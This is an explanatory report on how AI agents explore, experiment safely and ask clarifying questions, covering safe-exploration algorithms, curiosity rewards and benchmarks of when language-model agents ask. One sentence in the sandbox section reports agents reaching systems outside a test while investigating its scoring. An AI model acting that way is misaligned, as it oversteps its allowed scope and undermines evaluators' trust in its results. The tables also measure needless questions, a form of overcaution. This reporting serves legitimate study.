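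This is early evidence, from the same year as Amodei and colleagues' remark, that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to experiment. But the agent's pokes could not do any damage, and its only task was to answer the question.

#### Potions and stones

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) has more complicated hidden rules. An agent dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable, then drops the stones into a cauldron for points. The potions' effects stay fixed for the ten trials of an episode but change between episodes, with 167,424 possible sets of rules. Some patterns hold in every episode. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects. An agent that knows these patterns can learn about two potions by trying one.

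| Agent | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Chooses stones and potions at random until a stone is worth the maximum | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, a trained agent | 140.2 |
| VMPO, a trained agent | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer, which tracks every set of rules that is still possible | 284.4 |
| Oracle, which knows the rules from the start | 288.5 |

The ideal observer scored only 4.1 points less than the oracle, so an agent that experiments well loses almost nothing by starting without the rules. Yet VMPO closed only about 8 percent of the gap between the random strategy and the ideal observer. By trying so many potions, it revealed nearly everything about the rules, but it didn't use this information, which is a different problem from the failure to look described in the previous section. It used as many potions in the last trial as in the first, while the ideal observer used fewer.

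VMPO did no better when it received a plain list of the stones and potions, so difficult graphics were not the cause of its poor score. The score rose sharply when Wang and colleagues added the ideal observer's belief to this list. It also came close to the ideal when they instead trained the agent on extra prediction tasks, such as counting the stones and potions of each kind. A builder whose agent experiments constantly without improving could try both changes. Supplying the belief shows whether the agent can act on a good one, and the prediction tasks may help the agent form its own.

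#### AdA

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team got much better results with AdA, an agent described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in a simulated 3D world where objects can change when they meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. The task can hide all or part of such a rule, so the agent may have to discover which combinations are useful and which lead to a dead end.

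AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, with one to six tries at each. The world reset after each try, but the agent kept its memory. An automatic curriculum picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. On more than 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks, AdA did better on its final try when it had more tries. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did, although some players complained of lag. In one of these tasks, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right one, then used its remaining tries to do the same thing faster.

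Memory and the choice of tasks both mattered. An agent with a plain recurrent network failed to adapt. Adding attention, which lets a network refer back to particular past moments, recovered most of a transformer's performance. Picking tasks at random instead of using the curriculum gave much worse results, and a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million. This may explain part of the difference from *Alchemy*, but the two projects used different tasks and algorithms, so it is unclear how much.

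More recent work applies a similar approach to language models. In 2025, for example, training them over several attempts raised their success rates on *Minesweeper* and *Sokoban*.

These agents learned to experiment where a bad experiment does no lasting harm. If AdA destroys an object it needs, it gets the object back on the next try, and its reported score counts only the last try. Such training does little to teach a policy to test a gram of a substance behind a blast shield rather than a full tank. To learn that preference, the policy needs tasks where some mistakes carry over to later tries and where it can choose between a safer and a more dangerous way to find out the same thing.

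### Exploring only where return is possible

Research on safe exploration addresses lasting harm. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration algorithms assume an agent can always get back to where it was. That assumption fails for a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift, or a helicopter that has crashed.

They call an exploration policy $\delta$-safe if the agent could be recalled at a random time $T$ and still get home with probability at least $\delta$:

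$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{belief}}\big[\Pr(\text{the return policy reaches home from } S_T)\big] \ge \delta$$

Here $S_T$ is the agent's state when the recall comes. The average covers every way the world might work, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one is. The agent must also have a single return policy that works well enough across these possibilities, because knowing that some way home exists isn't enough if the agent doesn't know which one to take.

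Planning with the average behaviour of the world doesn't work. Suppose the way home includes a ledge that is either climbable or too high, with even odds. In an average model, each attempt to climb it succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is almost sure to get home. In reality, if the ledge is too high, every attempt fails.

Finding the policies that meet this condition exactly is intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. This stricter condition guarantees the required chance of return but makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

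The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and be unable to get out. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy of its height map over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in the map's entropy |
|---|---|
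| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model did as badly, even with the requirement set at 98 percent. Among the rovers that used the method, a lower requirement led to more exploration, at least in this one area.

The method needs a lot of prior knowledge. The rover began with a satellite map at one metre per pixel and information about which slopes it could climb. The builder also has to choose $\delta$ with the possible loss in mind. If being stranded reduced the reward by 1,000, as an explosion does in the chemistry case, a 2 percent chance of it would reduce the reward by 20 on average, twice the reward for a safe reaction.

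An agent that can return to an earlier state can still cause harm before it does. For example, a patient may recover completely from a treatment and still have been in pain during it. Limiting that kind of harm requires a separate rule about what the agent may try.

### Expanding a set of safe choices

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) propose a rule for experimenting safely in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their examples is choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some settings help and others hurt. A doctor can start with a setting already known to be safe and move gradually to similar ones.

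Their algorithm, SafeOpt, keeps a measured quantity $f$ above a threshold $h$. It assumes that $f$ can't change by more than $L$ for each unit of distance between two settings. If $\ell(x)$ is a lower limit on the value of $f$ at a safe setting $x$, then another setting $x'$ is also safe when

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. For example, let $f$ be the difference between the pressure a reactor can withstand and the pressure inside it, with a threshold of zero. At 20°C, the difference is at least 3 bar, and a chemist believes it changes by at most 0.2 bar per degree. The rule allows temperatures up to 35°C. If a trial at 30°C shows that the difference there is still at least 2 bar, the limit rises to 40°C.

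Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings whose results might enlarge the set. It tests the one whose value is most uncertain. A simpler algorithm that searched only for high values among the safe settings sometimes got stuck, because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the set whose results would have shown that better ones were safe.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt very rarely chose a setting below the safety threshold, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule quickly chose one. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses the same approach to tune a quadrotor's controller, starting from settings known to fly the aircraft acceptably.

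In these problems, one trial doesn't affect what the agent can try next. But a moving robot has to reach each place before testing it, and then get out again. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore adds to SafeOpt's rule the requirement that the agent can return, and tests this method on a rover exploring an unknown map.

#### The assumptions behind the guarantee

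SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the limit $L$ being correct. If the pressure difference in the reactor could shrink by 0.3 bar per degree, it might reach zero at 30°C, and the rule would wrongly allow every temperature up to 35°C.

The lower limit $\ell$ depends on another assumption. SafeOpt calculates it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts $f$ at each setting with a margin of error. For the margin to be reliable, the user has to supply an upper bound on the norm of $f$, which reflects how large and irregular the function is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that in most practical cases nobody can derive this bound from realistic prior knowledge. A bound that is too low can lead to unsafe trials, and one that is too high can stop the algorithm from exploring at all. The user can't find the right value by trial and error, because even the first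 trial has to be safe.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice as long as they rely on this bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) responds by estimating the bound from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. The user no longer has to guess the bound, but the proof still depends on other assumptions.

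Other recent work extends the basic rule to harder settings. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) applies it where the results of actions are partly random and where a robot has to handle unfamiliar objects. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that its agent stays safe at every step with high probability. The proof assumes an initial set of safe states, then uses a known limit on how quickly safety can change to show that each addition to the set is safe if the previous ones were. This guarantee still requires a safe place to start and a limit like $L$, eleven years after SafeOpt.

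### Simulators and sandboxes

Trials in a simulator do almost no harm, so an agent can repeat dangerous actions as often as it needs to, but what it learns may not carry over to the real world. Amodei and colleagues expected that agents would probably always need some real-world exploration, because simulators can't capture every complex situation. They suggested that an agent could learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously outside it.

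*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed a set of small environments in which careless exploration leads to disasters that a clever agent could predict and avoid. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes one, in which an agent must cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. At each step, the environment tells the agent how far it is from the nearest water, so it can avoid the water without first falling in. A real robot would need a sensor or some prior knowledge to get the same warning.

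A coding agent can run trials in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system it is working on. Suppose it has written a script to delete duplicate customer records. It can run the script on a copy of the database, see which records disappear and discard the copy if the script deletes too much. The trial is low-stakes only if the sandbox really is isolated. If the script also emails each affected customer and the sandbox can reach the mail server, the trial will send real emails. A copy with only a thousand records also may not show that the script would lock the live database for an hour.

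In an August 2026 report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described agents that reached systems outside a test while investigating how it was scored. Builders therefore have to set the permitted scope of a trial as well as the penalty for running it.

### Whether the agent must already know what is safe

An obvious objection is that an agent can only choose a safe trial if it already knows which trials are safe, in which case it may not need to experiment. Each method does need some knowledge in advance:

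| Method | What someone must know beforehand | What can happen if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hidden rules | Which dangers the agent will face after training | The agent experiments as if every mistake will be undone |
| Exploring only where return is possible | How likely each version of the unseen world is, and what the agent can do in it | The agent gets stuck |
| Expanding a safe set | A safe starting point, a threshold and a limit on how quickly safety changes | The agent approves a dangerous trial |
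| Simulator | Which features of the real world the danger depends on | The agent learns the wrong lesson |
| Sandbox | Every connection to the outside, and how the copy differs from the live system | The trial does real damage, or misses a fault |

An agent can know that a trial is safe without knowing its result. A chemist, for example, can calculate that one gram of a mixture holds too little energy to break the blast shield, even if she doesn't know whether it will explode. Similarly, Amodei and colleagues point out that someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

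The objection is stronger when a small trial has no such limit on its harm. A computer worm run on one machine, for example, can copy itself to others. The objection is also stronger when every route to a better option passes through something that may be unsafe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) acknowledges that its method can't discover safe policies cut off in this way. SafeOpt has the same limitation, since it guarantees only the best choice it can reach by safe steps.

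In those cases the agent has to abstain or ask a person. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may need to explore too often, or too quickly, for people to check every action, so it has to judge which trials are risky enough to ask about. It also has to weigh the penalty for asking. In the chemistry case, consulting a chemist who could always recognise an explosive mixture would be worthwhile at any penalty below 9 if there were no safe test, but only below 1.5 if the agent had a perfect test of its own.

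## Seeking experience that covers the situations ahead

Practice improves the system that interprets what the agent perceives, so it helps with later cases, whereas a look or a small trial helps with the current one. In the example from Amodei and colleagues, an agent practises listening to accented speech. To choose well what to practise, an agent has to consider what it does badly, how fast it can improve, and how often it will need the skill.

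### The value of one more recording

Suppose a speech system has trained on 10,000 recordings of plain speech and 100 of accented speech, and 30 percent of the speech it will hear at work is accented. Assume that after $n$ recordings of one kind, its error rate on that kind is $1/\sqrt{n}$. It then gets 1 percent of plain words and 10 percent of accented words wrong, and its expected error rate at work is

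$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.037$$

If a kind of speech makes up a share $w$ of the work and the system has $n$ recordings of it, one more recording reduces the expected error by about $w/(2n^{3/2})$. That is 0.00000035 for plain speech and 0.00015 for accented speech, about 430 times as much. Accented speech is less common at work, but the system has a hundredth as many recordings of it, which multiplies the reduction by 1,000 because $n$ is raised to the power of 3/2.

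Another 1,000 plain recordings would lower the expected error rate from 3.70 to 3.67 percent, while another 1,000 accented ones would lower it to 1.60 percent. The system should train only on accented speech until it has about 5,700 accented recordings, when another recording of either kind would help equally. After that, 36 percent of its training recordings should be accented, more than the 30 percent it will encounter in use.

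This calculation assumes that practice on one kind of speech doesn't help with the other, and that practice always helps. The second assumption is false for recordings made next to a drill if the system gets half the words wrong however often it hears them. An agent that always practised whatever it did worst would then listen only to those recordings.

### Rewarding novelty and disagreement

An agent exploring a building or a game has no list of categories with counts, so researchers replace the calculation with an intrinsic reward. The simplest is a novelty bonus, such as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has already tried the same action in the same state.

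Exact counts are of little use with camera images, which rarely repeat. Random Network Distillation (RND) replaces the count with a learned estimate. It trains one network to copy the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights. The trained network's error is larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

Novelty bonuses fade as the agent learns the task, which can leave gaps in its experience. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked where agents went in a grid of nine rooms with locked doors. An agent with a novelty bonus explored widely at first but soon kept mostly to the shortest path between the start and the goal. If that path were blocked after deployment, the agent would have little experience of other routes.

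*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) takes another approach. It trains several models to predict what the agent will observe next and rewards the agent for going where their predictions vary most. The idea comes from active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples it trains on. Plan2Explore, the method in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), applies this idea to a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. A set of small networks predicts one step ahead within the world model, and the variance of their predictions is the reward. The networks start with different weights and train on the data in different orders, so their predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and converge as the agent collects more data.

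*Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) describes a later agent that uses the same reward to train an exploration policy inside the learned simulator. The agent also practises reaching goals. An earlier version picked these goals at random, but the 2023 method picks goals from which further exploration should be most useful.

Disagreement among a robot's networks is more useful for choosing what to practice than for deciding when to look. A robot that looked only when its networks disagreed would never look into an ordinary mug, because they agree about it. That agreement does correctly indicate that the networks would learn nothing from more side views.

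### The noisy television

Suppose a robot that is rewarded for its prediction errors finds a television showing static. It can never learn to predict the next picture, so it keeps earning reward for as long as it watches. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. The noise may already be there, or the agent may cause it, for example by pressing a button on the remote control.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a small version of the problem, a grid of 900 cells that each show a picture of 200 black or white pixels. The pictures in one half of the grid never change, while every pixel in the other half is random on every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, so the error on a random picture never falls below about $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 = 7.07$.

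Each agent was given 35,000 steps, and its model was then scored on how well it predicted the fixed pictures. The scores are averages over five runs, and lower is better.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error on the fixed pictures |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the picture (RND) | 6.84 |
| Cells it has visited less often | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
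| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the location (RND) | 2.22 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error spent nearly all its time among the random pictures. RND failed in the same way when its input was the picture, but not when its input was the location, because a location stops being new even if its picture keeps changing. So a novelty bonus can resist noise if the designer already knows which inputs to leave out.

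Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can. The reward is the current error minus this prediction:

$$r_t = e_t - \hat{e}_\infty$$

For a random picture, both terms approach 7.07 and the reward disappears. For a fixed picture the model hasn't learned yet, the current error is the larger of the two, so the agent has a reason to return. The critic came within 5 percent of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the model had learned the pictures, because a cell's unpredictability is easier to learn than what it shows.

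The results for visit counts are harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang describe the agent that used visit counts as spreading its visits broadly, whether or not a cell is learnable, but the agent that moved at random did much the same and ended with less than half the error. The grid also has no obstacles, which makes random movement unusually effective, and the method has not yet been tested in a larger environment.

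The critic learns to predict the error that this particular model can't eliminate, which may not be true noise. If a speech network is too small to learn an accent, the reward for practising it will fade just as it does for static. The agent then avoids wasted practice, but it will still mishear the accent once deployed.

Hou, An and Du (2025) reward the agent for learning progress in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their method, LPM, trains a second network to predict the error the previous version of the model would have made. The reward is that prediction minus the current model's error. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that this reward is zero only when the model has learned nothing. They also show that comparing single measurements of the error can give a negative reward even when the model has learned something. This may be why the agent rewarded for one-step improvement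 did worse than random movement in the grid.

A test of LPM used a version of MountainCar, a simple control task whose state is a car's position and speed. The test divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and produced random readings.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative loss |
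|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 77% | 67% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement | 91% | 61% | 33.1% |
| RND | 46% | 28% | 38.5% |
| Error on features the agent can control | 91% | 13% | 85.9% |

LPM lost the least to noise, but disagreement covered more without noise. With noise, LPM's lead over disagreement is smaller than the variation between LPM's five runs. Disagreement should resist noise in the long run, since all the models settle on the same average prediction. Hou and colleagues point out that such methods need a lot of data before they can tell noise from ignorance, and the agent wastes much of its early exploration. The last method in the table ignores whatever the agent can't influence. That should help with a television someone else left on, but it helps little when the agent's own action switches on the noise.

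### Covering many states before the task is known

A designer who doesn't yet know the task can train an agent to visit as many different states as possible. Zisselman and colleagues, whose ExpGen agent explores whenever its networks disagree, trained its exploration policy this way. At each step, the reward is

$$r_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{near}} \rVert$$

where $s_t$ is a shrunken version of the current image and $s_t^{\text{near}}$ is one of the most similar images from earlier in the episode. The agent earns more for reaching places unlike those it has just seen. In one maze it visited every square it could reach except the goal, since reaching the goal would have ended the episode and the reward.

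*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) reports that its method, ROVER, covers two kinds of maze faster than the methods it was compared with. The finished policy can cover the same maze again with about a tenth as many samples. This is useful if the builder later needs fresh data, for example because the rewards are random and the agent has to sample each place several times.

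An agent can visit every state in its training environment and still miss situations it will face later. For example, a robot could visit every position in a kitchen where everyone speaks with the same accent and never hear a different one. To give it that experience, someone has to add speakers with other accents.

### Choosing the training environments

Designers can vary the environments, for example by adding recorded kitchen noise to clean speech or by generating new game levels. They can also let an algorithm choose among the environments they have. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) does this for game levels, favouring levels the agent still seems able to learn from.

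Zisselman and colleagues list PLR's published scores on the 16 Procgen games beside those of PPO, which doesn't favour any levels. Both trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. PLR scored higher on 13 games, the same on one and lower on two. It did much better in BigFish (10.9 against 2.9) and Chaser (6.9 against 3.1), but no better in Maze (5.5 against 5.6), so choosing well among 200 mazes apparently doesn't stop an agent from memorising them.

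The choice of tasks also mattered for AdA, the agent that learned to experiment in a simulated 3D world. It did much worse when its training tasks were picked at random. In both cases the algorithm could choose only from what the designers had supplied, so no order of practice could teach an accent that was missing from the recordings.

### Whether wider exploration helps in new environments

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, first compared epsilon-greedy exploration with a rule that favours actions the agent has seldom tried, using a grid of 25 squares. In training, the agent always started in one corner, four steps from the goal in the next corner. In testing, it started in a different corner, eight steps from the goal. Both agents learned the best route in training. From the new corner, the agent that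 had favoured seldom-tried actions reliably took the best route, while the epsilon-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied widely.

*Explore-Go* (2024) points out that the agent could have walked to the new corner during training. The test therefore shows that exploring a place helps an agent act in that place, which is less surprising than improvement in a place it could not have reached.

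Jiang and colleagues also tested their idea on Procgen, where agents are tested on levels they did not train on. Their method, EDE, uses several networks that each predict a range of possible returns for every action. The agent favours actions on which the networks disagree, regardless of how wide the predicted ranges are. EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Its mean score only matched that of IDAAC, which makes the policy ignore irrelevant features of a level, so wider exploration is not the only way to improve on new levels.

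Agents that explored wherever their total uncertainty was high did worse than DQN, a simpler algorithm with no bonus for exploring uncertain situations. Two levels can look the same at some point but lead to different returns, and the agent can't tell which level it is in. Repeated visits don't remove that uncertainty, so an agent that seeks it out wastes its practice, similar to the noisy-television problem.

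EDE also did well on Crafter, a survival game, scoring 11.7 percent compared with 4.3 percent for the same agent with its original exploration method. But Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so this mainly shows that the agent learned faster.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) explains how exploring familiar environments could help an agent in environments it could never have reached. In the paper's example, an agent has to move from one arm of a cross to its centre. Each of the four training versions has its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that only follows the best route can learn to choose its direction from the colour, and it then fails when the background is white. If it also visits the other arms in each version, every colour occurs with every direction, so choosing by colour no longer works.

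More exploration isn't always better, however. When an agent reaches a state it rarely visits, it has little experience of what would happen if it acted well from there, so it may learn a wrong value for that state. Explore-Go has the agent explore for a random number of steps at the start of each training episode, then treats the state it reaches as a new starting point. The agent learns only from what it does after that, so it learns to solve the task from many unusual states.

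Weltevrede and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, with 200 training layouts and 200 test layouts that the agent could not have reached in training. Explore-Go did better on the new layouts than agents that kept exploring throughout training. Those agents had tried a larger share of the possible states and actions, but their value estimates were less accurate. Explore-Go also improved results in new versions of a first-person maze, where the agent sees only what is in front of it. They acknowledge that their results don't fully isolate the effect of value accuracy, and that most of their tasks involve reaching a particular place.

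In Maze, as described earlier, the exploration policy trained by Zisselman and colleagues lost much less of its score on new levels than a policy trained on the game's reward. The difference between the policies was smaller in Jumper and Miner. In Jumper, the exploration policy scored 8.5 percent lower on new levels than on training levels, while the reward-trained policy scored 27.5 percent lower. In Miner, the figures were 4.3 and 13.1 percent. Training one policy on a mixture of the exploration reward and the game's reward helped in Maze, but less than keeping the policies separate. ExpGen did not solve Dodgeball, where every method tested scored poorly.

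Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that broader training experience helps in new environments of the same kind. They are weaker evidence about perception, because the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels. When a speech system trained on one accent is used with another, the kind of input changes.

### An agent that recognises its own weakness

In the speech example, someone had already sorted the recordings into plain and accented and knew that 30 percent of future speech would be accented. A designer with that information can choose the recordings for the agent. An agent that chose for itself would have to notice its mistakes, work out what they had in common, and find suitable practice.

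Evidence for this is indirect. In the closest experiments, an agent directs its exploration by an estimate of its own ignorance, as in EDE and Plan2Explore. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents that train without any task and must later perform whichever one they are given. Most earlier methods used a separate exploration policy that ignored what the agent still had to learn. The new method sends the agent where its value estimates are most uncertain, and the paper reports that the agent learns good policies from significantly less data.

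All these agents explore during training, using a measure of ignorance that a designer built in. None of the experiments tests whether a deployed agent that keeps mishearing an accent will seek out recordings of it.

Practising speech recognition is also harder than practising prediction. An agent that predicts its next observation learns a moment later whether it was right, but a speech system that hears an unfamiliar accent needs transcripts or a person to correct it. The speech system's network also has to keep learning after deployment. Listening is harmless, but a robot that practised carrying hot coffee would need the same limits as in any other trial.

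### Preparing for conditions the agent has not met

An agent can't calculate the value of practice exactly without knowing what it will face, but a rough estimate is often enough. In the speech example, one more accented recording is worth more than one more plain one if accented speech makes up more than about 0.1 percent of the work. A designer could record 200 people at the new workplace without transcribing anything. If 60 of them had an accent, the true share would probably be between 24 and 36 percent. An accented recording would then be worth about 320 to 560 times as much as a plain one, and anywhere in that range the designer would choose to collect more accented speech.

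If no sample is available, the agent can spread its practice evenly. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ideal is for a robot to practise what its later tasks will require. Nobody can know in advance which data those tasks will need, so the method has the robot practise whichever behaviours are rarest in its data so far.

Practising every situation equally prepares an agent for whichever ones occur, but it can lead to more errors than practising only those. Suppose there are 20 kinds of speech, and an agent with no earlier practice has time for 10,000 recordings. With 500 recordings of each kind, its error rate is 4.5 percent whichever kinds it meets. If the designer had known that only two kinds would occur, in the proportions 70 to 30, the same 10,000 recordings could have reduced the error rate to 1.4 percent. But an agent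 that had practised only those two would be unprepared for the other 18.

Whether practice is evenly spread also depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If the designer lists ten varieties of plain speech and puts all accents into an eleventh category, an agent that practices each category equally spends only 9 percent of its time on accents. It gets no practice with an accent that nobody thought to list or record. When it hears a sentence in that accent, it is too late for practice to help with that sentence, so the agent has to notice that it may have misheard and move closer or ask the speaker to repeat it.

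## Training language-model agents to inspect and ask

Many agents built on language models can now ask someone to repeat or explain something. Some of the text a language model produces can be a command to search the web, open a file, run a test, enlarge part of an image or ask the user a question. The result is added to the model's input, so the model can use it for the rest of the task.

An agent makes a clarifying observation when it opens a file to settle a doubt, and it runs a low-stakes experiment when it tries a script on a copy of a database. Asking the user is another way to get a clarifying observation, but it takes the user's time, and the user may not know the answer.

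These agents are widely used. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, it finds coding agents at work in over twice as large a proportion of projects as in late 2025.

### How often a deployed agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These were the most common reasons for stopping:

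| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An agent that asks when it is unsure should ask more on complex tasks, which usually leave more undecided. But these figures don't show whether the questions were necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. Claude also sorted the stops into these categories itself.

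Interruption data suggest that the agent also sometimes fails to ask when a question would help. In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users probably gave the agent information it could have asked for, but others may have been correcting mistakes that no question would have prevented.

Failing to ask a necessary question matters more when the agent works for a long time without stopping. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. If the agent makes a wrong assumption at the start of a long turn, it may have to redo all the work from that turn.

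These figures describe Claude, one of the most capable systems available at the time, which Anthropic trains to ask about ambiguous tasks. They don't show how much of the behaviour came from that training.

### Requests that leave something out

To test whether an agent asks at the right times, researchers need to know which requests are incomplete. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 well-described software faults and used a language model to write a vaguer summary of each. A second language model played the user, who had the full description and could answer questions about it.

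The agents almost never asked anything unless they were explicitly told to interact, even when the summary left out most of the details. When the researchers required them to ask, every model fixed more faults than it had from the summary alone, up to 74 percent more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent.

The researchers then made asking optional and gave the agents a random mixture of full descriptions and summaries. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a summary and how often it asked about a full description. The neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt said asking was critical to success.

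| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything, so its low rate of missed questions doesn't show that it could identify incomplete requests. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing fully described faults. Skill at a task therefore doesn't ensure that a model will detect missing information. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

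#### When a question is worth the interruption

With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes overall than Claude Sonnet 3.5, but it isn't always the better choice. Sonnet 3.5's rate of missed necessary questions was 8 percentage points lower, and its rate of needless questions was 33 points higher. If half of all requests are incomplete, Sonnet 3.5 is preferable when a missed question is more than about four times as bad as a needless one. If only a tenth are incomplete, the ratio has to be more than 37. So if a missed question wastes ten minutes and a needless one wastes one minute, Sonnet 3.5 is preferable when half of requests are incomplete, and Sonnet 4 is preferable when a tenth are.

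An agent can spare the user some questions by first looking for the answers itself. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information (0.171 and 0.179 on a measure that compares the agent's knowledge before and after asking).

Agents also have to use the answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw in Qwen 3 Coder's records that it often searched the code again even after the user had told it which files to change. It fixed 52 percent of the faults for which it had this information and 55 percent of the others, though the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

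#### Newer frontier models

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 341 software projects. Each agent started with a request of about a dozen words, questioned a simulated user for up to 20 rounds and then wrote a requirements document. Projects had an average of 193 requirements, and a question counted as useful if it clarified at least one of them. The document's score was the average across all the project's requirements, with 1 for each it covered, 0 for each it left out and −1 for each it contradicted.

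| Model | Useful questions, expert user | Useful questions, vague user | Document score, expert user | Document score, vague user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 8.0% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.3% | 15.3% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 25.5% | 0.44 | 0.31 |

Among these three, the model with the highest share of useful questions wrote the worst documents. This may be partly because GPT-5.6 Sol kept asking vague users questions for 14 or 15 rounds, while Gemini stopped after two or three, before it could ask many unproductive ones. But with expert users, both models stopped after two or three rounds, and GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote much better documents. It may have been better at combining the answers or at guessing what the user had left out. GPT-5.6 Sol also played the user in every conversation, which could have given it an advantage.

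The rates were low with vague users partly because those users left many details unspecified whatever the agent asked. Offering two concrete designs might work better than asking another open question, but the benchmark didn't test this separately. The benchmark also required every agent to work by asking questions, so it measured how well frontier models ask when a task calls for it, but not whether they would stop to ask during ordinary work.

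### Choosing what already looks good

An agent may fail to gather information even when it has worked out that it should. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandit problems. Given ten arms and 50 pulls, the two larger models tried only about 6.5 arms on average, even when they wrote out their reasoning before each choice. They usually stopped trying new arms after about ten pulls and kept choosing the best one they had found.

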